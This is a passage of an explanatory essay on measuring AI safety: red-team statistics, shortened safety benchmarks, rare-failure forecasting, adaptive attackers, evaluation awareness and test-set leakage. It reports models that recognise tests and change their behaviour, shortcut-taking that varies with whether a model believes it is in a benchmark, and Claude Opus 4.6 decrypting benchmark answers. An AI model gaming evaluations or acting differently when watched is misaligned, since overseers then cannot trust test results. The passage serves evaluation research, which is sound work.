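A red team's search for a failure doesn't show how often that failure will happen in use, because the team chooses inputs that seem likely to cause it, and nobody knows how often customers would send the same inputs. The measured success rate also depends on the definition of success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the success rate is 1% per attempt, but about 63% if the red team counts a success whenever any of 100 attempts works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because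 the rates measure different things.

A search that finds nothing can still be informative. Kaur treats a whole red-team campaign as one trial, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. Suppose a campaign would report a serious flaw 90% of the time if the assistant had one, and 10% of the time if the assistant were acceptable. If the campaign reports no flaw, the odds of a serious flaw fall to one-ninth of what they were. If the false-alarm rate were 85% instead of 10%, the odds would fall by only a third. Kaur recommends measuring the detection rate on a reference model known to have the flaw, but notes that laboratories almost never report this rate.

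### Shortened safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks are long, and most language models handle most of their items safely. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* tests whether a small part of a benchmark is enough to rank models. It uses six benchmarks, with results from 29 to 82 language models on each. In every random split, the researchers held out ten models and used the rest to fit an item response theory (IRT) model and choose items. They compared the ranking of the ten held-out models on the chosen items with their ranking on the full benchmark.

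Agreement is measured by Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. Each row of the table gives the agreement at the smallest tested size where adaptive selection reached 0.90. It never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row uses the largest size tested. The fixed sets come from the method described earlier that adds whichever item most reduces the source models' standard errors.

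| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology part | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

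Where selection worked, fixed sets needed 80% to 92% fewer items than the full benchmark to reach an agreement of 0.90, and 99.8% fewer on AIR-Bench. Random choice did equally well on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, random choice reached 0.90 with about 556 items, fewer than any other method needed, although the IRT methods did better with very small sets (with 19 items, they reached about 0.71 and random choice reached 0.46). Even on AIR-Bench, random choice caught up at around 50 items. These savings do not include the computation needed to run the source models on the full benchmark.

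A correct ranking does not show how large the absolute risk is. Three assistants that leak addresses on 1, 2 and 3 requests in 10,000 are ranked the same way as three that leak them on 10%, 20% and 30% of requests. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 language models scored above 95%. IRT separated them clearly, but a company deciding whether to release one needs to know how often it fails and how badly.

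The selection also removes items that a safety team might want to keep. Before building fixed sets, the researchers discarded items with almost no variation between language models. With at most 82 models, this means every model behaved the same way on the discarded items. Such an item can't affect a ranking of those models, but if they all refused a dangerous request, the item could still help detect a new model that doesn't refuse it.

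The method also gives each language model a single safety ability per benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that a model may resist direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document, and that results differ between topics such as violence, self-harm and deception. A single ability could hide a weakness on a rare kind of item behind good results on common kinds, as happened when Hofmann and colleagues used one ability for several benchmarks.

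### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures can still include requests that would sometimes cause one, because each request has its own probability of causing a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. With random sampling and 10,000 runs per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

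Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict the worst request in a much larger deployment. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

One forecasting method plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points often lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the scores of rarer requests.

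For example, suppose one support request in 100 has a leak probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, to 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19. The worst request in a million would then leak an address about 6.5% of the time, even if the company saw no leak in its test.

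Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

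Some errors were much larger. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average errors in the probabilities themselves were all below 0.02.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The line must stay straight well beyond the test data, and the test set must contain the kinds of request that will score highest in deployment. If the test set lacks a rare, dangerous kind, the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high, so the errors can partly cancel.

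They checked the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven language models, by 1.8 orders of magnitude in one example chosen to show a large error. This test is harder than most of those by Jones and colleagues, whose requests for each substance all came from one generating prompt and may have been more alike.

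Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the language model until the forecast becomes accurate. In an experiment where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords not used in training. But a language model trained against a risk score might lower the score without becoming safer. Their score covered only the first token of each reply, so they also sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger version. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training, including 170 where the leak came after the first token, and in none after training.

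Forecasting needs a random sample of requests. The tenth-highest score among 1,000 requests marks the top 1% of traffic only if those requests are representative. An I-optimal set contains a larger share of unusual requests than real traffic does, so a request's rank in the set is weak evidence of how rare it is in use.

Measuring very small probabilities also takes a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific answer, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues' estimator covers any answer that a grader considers harmful and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) concentrates sampling on partly written replies that seem more likely to end in failure. Such methods can overlook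 one form of a failure. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* gives the example of a method that makes one insulting word more common but not another, and so underestimates how often insults occur.

### Users who look for failures

These calculations treat the target distribution as fixed, but some users will change their requests until one works. If one of them finds a wording that makes the assistant reveal addresses, and 500 others copy it, the year's leaks rise from 100 to 600. The old log may not contain that wording, in which case the moment matrix B gives it no weight. Jones and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that users don't adapt.

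Published collections of harmful prompts don't fill the gap, because nobody knows how closely they resemble real attacks. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was about 0.19 between benchmark prompts and about 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The benchmarks therefore differ from ordinary traffic, but they could still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to test this.

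Evaluators respond by repeating red-team campaigns from scratch with different people and checking whether a defence also works against kinds of attack its developers did not use. After release, they can monitor real traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability seen so far and updating the forecast as requests arrive. The support company could add newly discovered kinds of request to its target distribution each month, but it could add a new attack only after someone had tried it.

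### Language models that recognise a test

Another assumption is that the language model treats a test request like a real one. If it doesn't, we can write the score as

score = f(x)'β + δt + u + e

where t is 1 in a test and 0 in real use. Every run in the test set has t = 1, so the results can't separate δ from the constant term. No choice of items can fix this. An evaluator could test every request in the log and still be wrong by δ about real use.

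Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 of them to classify 746 transcripts. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors. The researchers treat this as an upper limit on how often language models recognise tests without being asked. The scores also depend on the transcripts used, because the choice of language model that wrote the replies affected how much real use looked like a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese language models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

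Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes its behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour.

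A small experiment suggests that telling a model its task is part of a benchmark can have a large effect on its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the first sentence of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered one kind of task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

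Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. All six language models in their OpenAI study behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but giving them an objective for the test moved the results substantially, in opposite directions for the correct objective and an incorrect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. So δ can be positive, negative or close to zero, and evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

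Some evaluators have responded by withholding results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading language model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the tests were variants of three scenarios, all of which the model had recognised as tests. More variants would not have helped, because the set effectively contained only three items.

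Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a benchmark is alongside its scores. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between tests and real use directly, which comes closer to estimating δ. The support company could do the same by releasing the assistant to a few customers, grading a random sample of their conversations, and comparing the results with its predictions. This would give it runs with t = 0 as well as t = 1. This limited release is reasonable for refunds, but not for a failure so harmful that it must never reach a customer.

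### Tasks with many steps

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task. If each action has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, a task with 200 actions has about a 2% chance. The company therefore has to say whether its failure rate is per action or per task.

As with the customer conversations discussed earlier, the design formulas need features that the evaluator can't know before the run, because each action changes what the agent sees next. The dangerous moment, such as when the agent sees a warning it should obey, may not come up in most runs.

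Evaluators can deal with this by writing tests that include the dangerous situation. Suppose the agent ignores such a warning in 5% of the tests that contain one, and warnings appear in one real task in 500. The failure rate in use is then 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000 tasks. About 200 tests with a warning would produce ten failures, while it would take about 100,000 random tasks to produce the same number. Unlike a red-team search, these tests give a failure rate for real use, because the company knows how often the situation arises.

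The calculation works only if the agent reacts to a planted warning as it would to a real one. Hsu and Arnesen studied tests that place warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, and the gap they found suggests that agents may react differently. If so, the company would have to compare planted warnings with real ones from its own records before relying on the 5%.

### Published test sets

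Once the questions and answers in a fixed test set are public, they can end up in training data. Predictions depend on results from the chosen items carrying over to similar items, but success from memorised answers doesn't carry over. If an assistant would normally pass 80% of requests but has memorised half of a 200-item test, it will score about 90%.

Answers can also leak during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) is about a benchmark that asks language models to find obscure facts on the web. The benchmark's answers had appeared in papers, blog posts and software discussions, where a model could find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

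Leaks do more damage when the test set is small, because a score that depends on six items can change completely if two of them leak. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets private and control access to them. The support company's log is already private, but the company still has to keep the test requests out of the data it uses to train or adjust the assistant.

The company can also check for leaks by drawing a fresh random sample from the same part of the log and comparing the results. If the assistant scores 90% on the old 200 items and 80% on 200 new ones, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a leak this large would usually be visible. An I-optimal set could be easier or harder than the traffic even without a leak, so the old items must also be a random sample, or the company must compare requests of the same kind. Replacing part of the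 set each time limits the damage from leaks, but the company loses some of the precision it gets from giving every version the same requests.
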